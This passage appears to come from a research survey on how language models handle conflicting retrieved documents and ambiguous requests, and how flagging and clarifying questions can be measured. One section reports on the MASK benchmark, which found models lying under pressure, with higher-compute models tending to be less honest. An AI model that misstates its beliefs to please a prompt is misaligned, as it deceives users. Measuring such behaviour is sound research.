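Lower scores are better. Suppose a text makes two claims. Two documents support the first, "Everyone should get vaccinated", and two contradict it by listing exceptions. Three documents support the second claim and none contradicts it. The count score is 1/2, and the ratio score is 0.25, the average of 0.5 and 0.

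The metric relies on the rule about partial support rather than searching the text for an acknowledgement of the conflict. If the writer changes the first claim to "Most people should get vaccinated, but some people with severe allergies should not", the first two documents support its first half and the other two support its second. No document contradicts it, so both scores drop to zero.

The labelling step works well. On 2,293 claims with known labels, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict for only 2% of the other claims. But a low score does not prove that a text is candid, because a text also scores zero if it avoids the disputed subject or leaves out the dispute.

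Liu and colleagues tested whether instructions help by having three models write 100 three-paragraph reports on contentious topics from documents that contradicted each other. One prompt didn't mention conflict. A "balanced" prompt told the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and a more detailed one also told it to attribute information to its sources. The table shows the share of claims that were conflicting.

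| Model | No mention of conflict | Balanced prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The prompts had little effect, and the detailed one made Qwen3's score worse. This seems to contradict the large gain that Cattan and colleagues got from having Gemini classify disputes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the metric may be responsible. If a report writes "Source A recommends fasting, while source B warns against it", the metric's first step can split the sentence into two claims, each contradicted by a document. A reader would call that sentence balanced, but it adds two conflicts to the score. So the experiment can't show whether the models ignored the instruction or followed it in a form that the metric penalises.

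The labels were more useful as feedback. Liu and colleagues had models use Google results to answer two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They then showed each model the conflicts in its evidence and let it answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only encouraged attention to the evidence. The other three models gained one to two and a half points over their first answers. In one case, disagreement between documents exposed an ambiguity in the question "What is the biggest university in the country?", and a model changed its answer from the University of Phoenix to "It depends on which country you are in".

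### Systems that show conflicts and systems that settle them

Most systems designed for conflicting evidence settle the conflict and give the user one answer. Astute RAG does this, and so does *TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2026), which uses graphs of facts to resolve clashes between retrieved text and what the model learned in training. Three other designs show the conflict to someone, though not always to the user.

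Ye, Chen and colleagues call their system in *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) transparent because a developer can inspect the numbers behind each decision. The system scores how closely a passage matches the question's topic, how well it agrees with the question's facts, and how able the model seems to answer from memory. It feeds all three scores to the model as extra learned inputs. The model replaced its own answer with the retrieved one about 42% of the time when the memory score was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. The user still sees one answer, with no sign that the model's memory and the document disagreed.

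It is also unclear how well the system resists misleading passages. According to the paper's abstract, the system reduces how often these passages override correct knowledge by 29.3 points. But in the results for Llama 3 8B, a measure labelled "lower is better" rises from 19.5 with an ordinary prompt to 61.9 with the new system, so either the label or the claim must be wrong.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues trained the answering model itself in *From Evidence to Judgment* (revised 2026). They fine-tuned four open models on 862 examples, plus a few dozen more for each model, to write a "trace" before answering. In the trace, the model judges each document, then assigns the set to one of Cattan and colleagues' five types. It then writes either an answer with citations or a fixed sentence declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient.

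Training most improved the models' decisions about whether to answer. The documents were insufficient for 128 of the 736 test examples, so a model that always answered would make the right decision 82.6% of the time. None of the untrained models did clearly better than that, while the trained ones decided correctly 93–98% of the time. The trained models did about as well with a 40-word prompt that never mentioned the trace or the five types, so they had learned the procedure and weren't just following instructions. But a model's ability to abstain when the documents are insufficient is weak evidence of how it handles two good sources that disagree.

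Averaged over the longest and shortest prompts, the share of replies that suited the type of conflict rose only from 74% to 79%. The judges who scored this agreed with people only moderately, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving the trained models the correct conflict type added just 1.3 points, far less than the 24 that Cattan and colleagues saw in untrained ones. The trained models may have learned to identify the type, or the scoring may be too noisy to show much change. The trace contains a verdict on the conflict, but a user benefits from it only if the product displays the trace or the answer repeats the verdict.

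*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that lets a person decide how to resolve contradictions between documents. When someone uploads a document, GPT-4o mini compares its passages with similar ones already in the collection. If it finds a contradiction, the system holds back the new passage and shows the person both texts. The person can keep the old passage, the new one or both, or write a replacement. When a user later asks a question, a second check adds a warning to the answer if the passages used to produce it conflict.

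The researchers tested the system by uploading documents along with revised versions that contained substituted answers. The second check raised a warning for 80.6% of the questions whose passages included both versions of the relevant fact (the flagging rate) and for 14.5% of the questions whose passages had no conflict (the false-flag rate). Because this check is separate from the answering model, its warnings don't depend on whether that model mentions a problem.

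The check warns only when passages give incompatible values for the same attribute of the same thing at the same time. It should therefore flag 1963 against 1998 for the basketball player, but by design it should not warn about the professor. The answering model still has to handle same-name ambiguity.

With the upload check, a substituted passage reached the model for 18% of affected questions, down from 85%. Accuracy on those questions rose by 2.5 to 5.5 points, too little to be statistically reliable with 200 questions. The test also used a simulated person who always chose correctly. If a real uploader sees the conflict but keeps only one version, later users get an answer with no hint that there was another.

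### Chatbots in public use

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Fact-checkers scored the replies on five criteria. One was transparency, which includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty.

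None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several presented one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. Questions about these rules are ambiguous if they don't say where the person lives. For example, someone who asks whether prescriptions are free needs a different answer in England than in Scotland. The chatbots seem to have handled false information better than questions with several correct answers.

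Full Fact describes these omissions in general terms and does not measure how confidently the chatbots worded their answers. It also does not show that search made the chatbots less careful. Testing that would require asking the same questions with search turned off.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) found a similar weakness in search agents, which run many searches before they answer. It tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with prompts that neither encouraged nor discouraged questions. Nearly all of them became less accurate as the ambiguity got harder, and they tended to follow a plausible but wrong line of search without asking the user. An early wrong guess can be hard to notice because every later search returns documents about the wrong thing.

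### Whether trained flagging survives when documents are added

None of the studies described so far directly tests whether a model trained to flag ambiguity without documents still does so when answering from them. Kim and colleagues trained and tested their models without documents, while Mishra and colleagues used documents for both. CIGAsk's trivia test covered the reverse case, with documents in training but not in the test questions. Su and Cardie added passages to questions, but their models had not been specially trained to flag ambiguity.

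The missing comparison is between a model trained to flag ambiguity from questions alone and the same model before that training, with both answering the same questions with and without documents. AmbigQA's ambiguous questions and precise rewrites would suit the test. Each question would need several sets of passages:

- none
- passages about only one reading
- passages that cover several readings
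- passages about one reading, with a false answer planted in one of them

Training a model to flag ambiguity is tested hardest when the retrieved passages cover only one reading of the question, because a single answer then looks complete. The experiments with uneven support suggest that the model would miss many ambiguities in this case. When the passages cover several readings, even the untrained model should answer with a list more often, so without it as a baseline, researchers could mistake the effect of the documents for the effect of training. The planted error would show whether the trained model reports every disagreement as ambiguity.

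Existing question sets may leave out some of the most useful cases. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of clarifying questions, reasonably excludes questions whose ambiguity is visible only in the documents, because the models it tests are not given those documents. But a model that answers from search results will regularly receive such questions, and training on questions alone gives it no practice with them.

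## How to measure flagging separately from factual accuracy

Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for a clarifying question, and it can give a high score to a model that smooths over ambiguity. If 80 of 100 people who ask "Who played Annie?" mean the 1982 film, a model that always replies "Aileen Quinn" scores 80%, and the other 20 people can't tell they got the wrong actress.

Some tests let a model ask questions before it answers, but success then depends on the answering as well as the asking. In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026) trained one model to ask better questions about vague database requests and had a second model write the queries. On one set of hard requests, training raised the share of ambiguities that the questions resolved from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of correct queries stayed at 9.7%. The second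 model could rarely write such queries even with every ambiguity resolved.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Measuring flagging directly requires both the rate at which a model flags ambiguous requests, *H*, and the rate at which it wrongly flags clear ones, *F*. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people report faint signals, converts these rates into separate measures of how well the model detects ambiguity and how readily it flags.

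Signal detection theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of ambiguity. The amounts for clear and ambiguous requests follow bell curves of the same width, but the average is higher for ambiguous requests. The model flags a request when the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the averages, so a positive value means that the model is biased against flagging.

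The two rates are enough to work out both quantities. Let *z(p)* be the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Place the average for clear requests at 0 and the threshold at *t*. The share of clear requests above *t* is *F*, so *t* = −*z(F)*. The share of ambiguous requests above *t* is *H*, so *d′* − *t* = *z(H)*. It follows that

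$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = t - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The table applies these formulas to two invented models. The last two rows show how often each model correctly decides whether to flag.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate, *H* | 60% | 20% |
| False-flag rate, *F* | 20% | 2.6% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Threshold, *c* | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Right decisions if half of requests are ambiguous | 70% | 59% |
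| Right decisions if a tenth are ambiguous | 78% | 90% |

Model A flags three times as many ambiguous requests as Model B, but the two models detect ambiguity equally well. Model B has a higher threshold for flagging it. The share of correct decisions can't separate the ability to detect ambiguity from the tendency to flag it, because it favours Model A or Model B depending on how many ambiguous requests the test contains.

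In Su and Cardie's results, GPT-4 labelled few questions ambiguous and GPT-4o labelled most of them ambiguous. The same calculation gives the two models almost equal sensitivities, 0.53 and 0.55, but very different thresholds, 1.30 and −0.58. GPT-4 therefore detected ambiguity about as well as GPT-4o, and it missed most of the ambiguous questions because its threshold for using the label was higher.

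Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pair of models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, which tests when models use a software tool. Gemma 2 9B had an accuracy of 65% and Phi-3.5 mini 64%, with equal weight given to cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have, so the two models need opposite corrections.

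### What the formulas assume

The formulas are accurate only if the two bell curves are equally wide. Researchers can check this by measuring *H* and *F* at several thresholds and plotting *z(H)* against *z(F)*. If the widths are equal, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this check to three small models, using the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as evidence that the answer was right. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and as low as 0.52.

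That study was about factual answers, but a similar slope for ambiguity would undo the comparison between Models A and B. The usual measure of sensitivity for a slope *s* is

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\bigl(z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr)$$

With *s* at 0.6, Model A scores 0.92 and Model B 0.39, so Model A would be the better detector after all. Researchers can't estimate the slope from a single pair of rates, but they could have each model rate how ambiguous a request is on a scale, or repeat the test with instructions that make the model more or less cautious.

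Such instructions should move the threshold but not sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by asking models to judge whether a text was written by AI and changing the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. In the 14 comparisons where neither prompt made a model give nearly the same answer every time, the threshold always moved reliably, while sensitivity did so in only three. This supports treating the two as separate, but it also means that a measured threshold describes a model with a particular prompt, not the model alone. Cacioli found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, changed both threshold and sensitivity.

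Models that hardly ever flag are also hard to score, because *z*(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of requests. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to people trying to spot AI teammates. With this correction, a model that flags none of 100 ambiguous requests and none of 100 clear ones has a sensitivity of zero and a threshold of 2.58. Its replies contain no evidence of whether it can detect ambiguity, so the zero doesn't show that it can't.

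Estimating a low false-flag rate also requires a large sample. If Model B were tested on 100 clear requests, its sensitivity would be 1.5 with one false flag and 0.8 with five.

### Holding knowledge constant

A model that has learned about only one film of *Annie* can't detect that a question about "the film" is ambiguous, so its sensitivity to ambiguity depends partly on its factual knowledge. One way to control for this is to test each model on ambiguous and clear versions of a question that require the same facts. AmbigQA's questions and rewrites are a natural choice, but a model may respond to the detail added in the rewrites rather than to the difference in ambiguity.

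Dong and colleagues avoid this kind of clue by pairing each of two tools with each of two situations. They ask whether it is wise to use a humidifier or a dehumidifier in a room that is very dry or dangerously wet. Each tool is right in one room and wrong in the other, so neither the tool nor the room alone reveals the answer. All four questions depend on the same knowledge of what the tools do and what the rooms need.

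The same design would work for ambiguity. Suppose one table gives Acme's revenue for 2018 and 2019 but Birch's for 2019 only, and a second table gives both years for Birch but only 2019 for Acme. "What was Acme's revenue?" is ambiguous with the first table and clear with the second, and the reverse is true of the same question about Birch. A model that relied only on the question's length, its wording or which table it was given would flag ambiguous and clear cases equally often.

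Matched versions also help with longer tasks. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 software projects at three levels of vagueness and also provides a complete specification of each. The finished software must pass the same tests whichever version the agent receives, so an agent's result with the complete specification shows how well it can build the project when nothing is missing. Peng and colleagues found that agents that uncovered more of the hidden requirements did not necessarily pass more tests.

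A stricter control keeps only the ambiguous questions for which a model answers every precise rewrite correctly. Any failure to flag these can't be due to missing facts. But even the best model in Su and Cardie's study met this standard for only 22% of the ambiguous questions, or about 127 of 575. With so few questions, a measured flagging rate of 20% has a margin of error of about seven points. The remaining questions are probably about better-known subjects. They also differ from model to model, so a fair comparison would use only the questions that every model passes.

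This control should not change which questions count as ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) criticises definitions of ambiguity that depend on one model's knowledge, because the labels then depend on which model is used and can change each time it is updated.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in measuring honesty, where many supposed tests give higher scores to models that know more. Each of its 1,500 examples has a factual claim, a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact. The model's consistent answer to the neutral questions counts as its belief. If the model contradicts that belief under pressure, the benchmark counts that as a lie. A false belief makes the model inaccurate but not dishonest.

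Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of the examples and Grok 2 in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (a correlation of −0.60).

To adapt this test to ambiguity, researchers could ask a model a neutral question such as "Which films of *Annie* are there?" and then check whether it mentions those films when asked "Who played Annie?" Unlike a request to label a question as ambiguous or clear, the neutral question doesn't tell the model to look for ambiguity. MASK itself would miss smoothing over because it counts false statements, not omissions. The answer "Aileen Quinn" would pass because it is true of the 1982 film.

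### Consistency across domains and wordings

If flagging is a trait, a model with a high threshold for flagging ambiguity in one domain should also have a high threshold in others. The comparison should use thresholds because consistently high sensitivity would only show a general ability. Dong and colleagues made this comparison for a related disposition, readiness to act. They measured 44 open models on their questions about tools and rooms, then used four other tests to compare the 18 models whose measurements were most reliable.

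Sensitivity carried over to three of the four tests, but the threshold mostly didn't. The correlation between models' thresholds on the original test and on When2Call, the test of tool use on which Gemma and Phi behaved so differently, was −0.01. The correlation was also near zero for QuestBench, which has models judge whether they have enough information to solve a problem. The only clear correlation, 0.51, depended on three models. Yet within the original test, nearly all the reluctant models stayed reluctant when the researchers rephrased the questions five ways. By this measure, the models' habits are stable but don't extend far beyond one kind of task.

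Training gave a different result. Dong and colleagues steered four models towards acting by changing their internal numbers, then trained each original model to imitate its steered copy. The training used only the questions about tools and rooms, but it made the models readier to act on all six other tests. On QuestBench, this meant they were readier to say they had enough information. Sensitivity on the original test did not change significantly.

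Both results would make sense if a model has a general readiness to act and each task adds its own adjustment. Models with the same general readiness could then have different thresholds on a given task, while a change in general readiness would shift a model's threshold on every task. A study of flagging should therefore measure correlations between domains and also test whether shifting the threshold in one domain changes it in the others.

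A model's threshold can partly reflect a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues also asked their questions in reverse, as in "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" meant that the model should act. For four of the 16 models tested, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for answering "No". The shift toward acting after training was also largely a preference for "Yes", but the models also became readier to act in the two of six tests that had no yes-or-no answers. Researchers who ask models to label questions should likewise ask both "Is this question ambiguous?" and "Is this question clear?"

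### Benchmarks that score asking apart from solving

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure the quality of a model's questions separately from the quality of its final work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), released in October, tests the newest models of the three. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client until it decides to stop. The researchers then freeze the conversation and start two separate runs from it.

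In one run, the agent builds the software, and the implementation score is the share of tasks that pass every test. In the other, it answers a total of 512 questions about what the client wants, and the clarification score gives half marks for incomplete answers. The runs are separate because a question about which cancellations qualify for a refund, for example, could alert the agent to a requirement it had missed.

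| Model | Implementation score | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

The two scores correlate at 0.89 across the nine models, but they sometimes differ on individual requirements. Depending on the model, the agent explained a requirement correctly but failed its tests in 6–8% of cases, and explained it wrongly but passed them in 2–6%.

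An agent can also earn part of the clarification score without asking questions. With no client to question, GPT-5.6 Luna still scored 41%, presumably by inferring requirements from the request and the files supplied. It scored 72% when it could talk to the client and 93% when it was given a full list of requirements. The corresponding implementation scores were 6%, 49% and 75%. The gap between talking to the client and having the full list is consistent with another finding, that agents stopped asking early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

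Ghoroghchian and colleagues separate the two skills more completely by giving them to different models. Their benchmark, AmbiTab, also from October 2026, has 8,380 database requests, such as "list the top earners", which doesn't say how many people to list or what counts as earnings. Qwen3 8B asks the clarifying questions and Qwen3 Coder 30B writes the query. On the main dataset, the query writer's success rate was 26.3% with no clarification, 86.2% with every ambiguity resolved, and 66.7% with Qwen3 8B's questions, so the questions closed about two thirds of the gap.

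They also score the questions directly. Recall is the share of ambiguities that the questions resolve, and precision is the share of questions that resolve a new one. On held-out requests from the same dataset, Qwen3 8B had 68% recall and 31% precision. Training it on a combination of the two scores raised recall to 83% and precision to 37%. Success rose from 59.5% to 71.9% with the same query writer, so the improvement must have come from the conversations. Both models are small, and the study used no frontier model.

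*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, March 2026) tests 11 coding agents, the newest of which use 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It makes each of 750 programming problems ambiguous in three ways: by removing the goal, removing technical requirements or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The measures include how many of the missing requirements an agent recovers and how many turns it takes. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of them, in an average of 1.5 turns each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in 2.4 turns, because it tended to ask about one detail at a time.

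ClarEval also combines the two measures. An agent earns 1/log₂(*n* + 1) points for each missing requirement it recovers in turn *n*, or 1 point in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Its score is the total divided by the number of missing requirements. GPT5-Coder scored 0.72 and Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.37.

Agents that asked good questions in a single reply did not always do so in a conversation. Across the 11 agents, the correlation between the two settings was 0.32, which is too low to distinguish from chance. Aider, a coding tool running on GPT-5, covered 83% of the key points in its first reply but only 38% in the conversation test.

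Researchers can't convert ClarEval's or SWE-Clar's scores into sensitivity and threshold, because neither benchmark includes clear tasks. AmbiTab's precision score penalises needless questions, but it isn't a false-flag rate, because most of those questions come up in conversations about ambiguous requests.

### Disputed labels

All these measures depend on someone deciding which requests are ambiguous, and people disagree about this. Lee and colleagues argue that earlier datasets confuse ambiguity with variety in the answers. They call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. "Where is the Colosseum?" is therefore clear, even though Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct answers. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia. By this standard, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier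 methods flagged as ambiguous are clear.

Wrong labels make a model look worse at detecting ambiguity than it is. A model that flags 60% of truly ambiguous questions and 5% of truly clear ones has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.9. If a fifth of the questions labelled ambiguous are really clear and a tenth of those labelled clear are really ambiguous, its measured rates become 49% and 10.5%, and its measured sensitivity drops to 1.2.

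High agreement between annotators can be misleading. In *MARCH* (2025), five annotators judged whether 60 sampled questions were ambiguous, and pairs of them agreed 97.8% of the time. But nearly all the questions got the same label, so the annotators would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance, and the score for agreement beyond chance was only 0.59 out of 1. In He and colleagues' study of deceptive queries, the same kind of score was 0.875 overall, but the two annotators agreed on only 16 of the 20 deceptive queries in the sample.

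Some datasets leave out the difficult cases. To build a set of ambiguous questions about images, *AmbiSteer* (2026) had one annotator look at each of 1,928 questions, then dropped the 5.9% that the annotator couldn't classify with confidence and another 9.6% of poor quality. This makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than real use, where models also get borderline requests. Keeping such requests and reporting the results on them separately would show how a model responds to them.

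### Errors by judges and simulated users

Models often score the replies too. The judge in MASK agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time, and the one in AbstentionBench did about as well. That may be accurate enough for common behaviours, but not for rare ones. For example, a model might flag 5% of ambiguous requests and 1% of clear ones. If the judge misses 10% of real flags and counts a flag in 3% of replies that have none, the measured rates would be 7.4% and 3.9%, and most of the flags counted on clear requests would be the judge's errors. Sensitivity would appear to be 0.3 instead of 0.7.

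Researchers can correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions to estimate its false-positive rate and the share of real flags it catches. They subtract the false-positive rate from the measured flagging rate, then divide by the share of real flags caught minus the false-positive rate. In this example, (7.35 − 3)/(90 − 3) = 5%, which is the true rate.

Simulated users also make mistakes. SWE-Clar used GPT-5.6 Luna as the client, the supervisor that checked the client's replies, and the judge. The supervisor sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 draft replies, and about 300 of those 561 were wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the nine models tested, which could have biased the scores in its favour, although its clarification score was the lowest.

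A simulated user can also resolve ambiguities that the model's questions didn't address. Ghoroghchian and colleagues test for this by showing the asking model a request from a different task, then counting how many of the real task's ambiguities its questions are still credited with resolving. On one dataset, these questions got credit for 10% of the ambiguities when Qwen3 14B played the user and 71% when Gemma 3 27B did. Success on the real tasks was also higher with Gemma (69.3%) than with Qwen (57.7%), but the check suggests that better questions may not explain all of that difference.

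### Prompts that announce the test

SWE-Clar's instructions require the agent to clarify critical details, ClarEval's instructions encourage it to ask questions, and AmbiTab's default prompt tells the model to list terms that might be ambiguous. The scores therefore show how well models ask when told to, but give little evidence of whether they would ask in ordinary use.

Models trained as assistants may be especially responsive to such hints. In *Represented but misread*, base models gave too little weight to the stated share of AI texts, while the assistant-trained versions gave it too much in five of six model families. A prompt implying that many requests are ambiguous could similarly lower the threshold for flagging ambiguity.

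A better test would run the same mix of ambiguous and clear requests twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to look for ambiguity. If only the model's threshold for flagging changed, it could already detect the ambiguity and just needed a prompt to mention it. If its sensitivity also rose, the prompt helped it detect ambiguity that it otherwise misses.

### Flags that tell the user nothing

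A model that added "this may depend on the version" to every reply would have a sensitivity of zero, because it would flag clear and ambiguous requests equally. But if it added those words only when a request was ambiguous, it would score perfectly without naming a second film. Measures of sensitivity therefore need a separate check on what the flags contain.

*ConTra* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for clarifying questions about code. The method writes two plausible answers to a proposed question, generates three programs for each answer, and runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs. The question passes only if, on at least one input, at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. For example, a question about how to sort a list would pass if the order appears in the output, but a question about something that makes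 no difference to the program would fail.

They tested the method on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones, comparing each model's questions with a list of questions the benchmark's creators considered necessary. When GPT-5.5 was simply allowed to ask questions or write code, 59% of its questions were on the list, but they covered only 15% of it. The full method, which also searches widely for possible questions, raised coverage to 37% but lowered the share of GPT-5.5's questions that were on the list to 50%.

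The check on program behaviour rejects some questions that the benchmark's creators thought worth asking. Without it, GPT-5 mini's coverage rose from 35% to 39%, but the share of its questions that were on the list fell from 36% to 28%. For factual questions, a similar check could compare the answers that each possible reply would lead to. "Which film do you mean?" would pass, because each film has a different Annie, while "Do you mean the musical?" would fail, because all three films are musicals.

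## How often a model should flag ambiguity

Whether a model should flag an ambiguity depends on how likely its guess is to be wrong, how much a wrong guess would harm the user, and how much inconvenience the flag would cause.

### Weighing a question against a guess

Software designers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and helped put meetings in the calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and used this estimate to decide whether to create an appointment, ask the user about it or do nothing.

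Each option has one utility (a score from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is) if the user wants an appointment, and another if the user doesn't. The expected utility of acting is

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, and the program should choose the option with the highest result. The utilities in this table are invented.

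| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Creating the appointment is worth 0.2 + 0.8*p* on average, asking is worth 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*p*. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above one third and better than creating the appointment when *p* is below three quarters, so LookOut should ask only when its estimate of *p* is between those values.

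These cutoffs change with the circumstances. An unwanted appointment is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on other work. If that lowers the appointment's utility from 0.2 to 0, LookOut should be 80% sure before it acts without asking. Horvitz also let users set the utilities or the cutoffs.

LookOut also had ways to make its interruptions and mistakes less disruptive. It waited until the user had probably finished reading the message, and it withdrew a question that got no response. If it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing a day. Horvitz describes how the program worked but doesn't test whether its cutoffs served users better than a simpler rule would have.

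### Silence, a stated assumption or a question

Someone who asks a chatbot a question expects a reply. If the question is ambiguous, the model can guess silently, guess and state its assumption, or ask for clarification. Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the model would guess the more likely one. Suppose also that an uncorrected wrong guess causes the user 10 arbitrary units of trouble, and a clarifying question causes 2. If the model states its assumption, the user can correct a wrong guess with 3 units of trouble.

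| Reply | Cost if the guess is right (70%) | Cost if the guess is wrong (30%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Clarifying question | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Answer with the assumption stated | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |

If *q* is the probability that the guess is wrong, a silent guess has an expected loss of 10*q*, compared with 2 for asking, so asking is better when *q* is above 20%. Stating the assumption has an expected loss of 3*q*, so it is better than asking until *q* reaches two thirds. With only two readings, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so with these values the model should never ask. With three equally likely readings, asking and stating an assumption are equally good, and with four, asking is better.

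The table assigns no penalty to a stated assumption when the guess is right, but the user still has to read it. If reading it adds a penalty of 0.1, stating the assumption is still better than guessing silently whenever *q* is above 1.4%. In the earlier example, 95% of people who ask when *MasterChef Junior* starts mean the American broadcast. The average penalty there is 0.5 for a silent guess, 0.25 for a stated assumption and 2 for a question, so the model should state its assumption, which takes only half a sentence.

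Irreversible actions change the result. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete "the old report" and two files fit that description. If the agent permanently deletes the wrong one and then states its assumption, the user learns of the mistake too late to repair it. Stating the assumption therefore has an average loss of 3, the same as guessing silently, while asking has the lowest loss, at 2. If deleting the wrong file is a loss of 100 instead of 10, asking is best whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%. The agent could also move the file to a recovery folder, which makes the mistake repairable and removes most of the need to ask.

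The example also assumes that the user's reply always resolves the ambiguity. *Clarify-Then-Search* found that 60–70% of questions asked before a search got no usable information. If a question works only 35% of the time and the model guesses silently the rest of the time, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 0.65 × 3, or about 4, compared with 3 for guessing from the start. Asking is better only if questions work more than two thirds of the time.

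### When the model is unsure whether a request is ambiguous

The calculations so far treat the request's ambiguity and the probability of each reading as known. In practice, the model may flag a clear request by mistake. With the same losses as before, asking a question reduces the average loss from 3 to 2 if the request is ambiguous, but adds a loss of 2 if it is clear. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the request is more than two thirds likely to be ambiguous. Stating an assumption reduces the average loss by 2 if the request is ambiguous and adds 0.1 if it is clear, so it is worthwhile if the probability of ambiguity is above about 5%.

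This matters for models that detect ambiguity poorly. Of the questions GPT-4o called ambiguous in Su and Cardie's labelling test, annotators considered about 64% ambiguous. If the penalties in the example applied to all the questions GPT-4o called ambiguous, the average penalty would be 2 for asking, slightly more than the 1.9 for guessing silently, and about 0.7 for stating an assumption.

Poor detection is therefore a much stronger reason to use flags that take users little effort than to stay silent. A model should also state assumptions far more readily than it asks questions, so no single flagging rate is right for every kind of flag.

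### What people do

People also ask for clarification less often than they encounter ambiguity. In the conversations Shaikh and colleagues studied, human teachers and emotional supporters asked clarifying questions in only 3–4% of their turns. Madge and colleagues studied Minecraft conversations that show more of what people do instead of asking.

The 100 conversations contained 182 clarifying questions, and about three quarters of the conversations had at least one. They also contained 218 confirmation questions, such as "like that?", which builders typically asked after placing some blocks. Sixteen phrases, such as "the red end", could have referred to more than one thing in the Minecraft world, but no builder asked which one the architect meant.

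The ease of fixing mistakes explains this well. Placing or removing a block takes seconds, and the architect can correct a mistake as soon as the builder makes it. The builders still made their guesses visible. A builder who places a block and asks "like that?" shows the architect how they interpreted the instruction and invites a correction, which is close to answering with a stated assumption. The language models in the study never produced this kind of question.

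Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 phrases. But the researchers had told the models to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, so this doesn't show how often the model would ask by default. Llama 2 13B asked about none of the phrases with the standard prompt, and asked about three of them after seeing a worked example of reasoning. Madge and colleagues consider this evidence that reasoning helps models ask. But the example ended with a clarifying question about which of three blue blocks the architect meant, so the model may have copied it.

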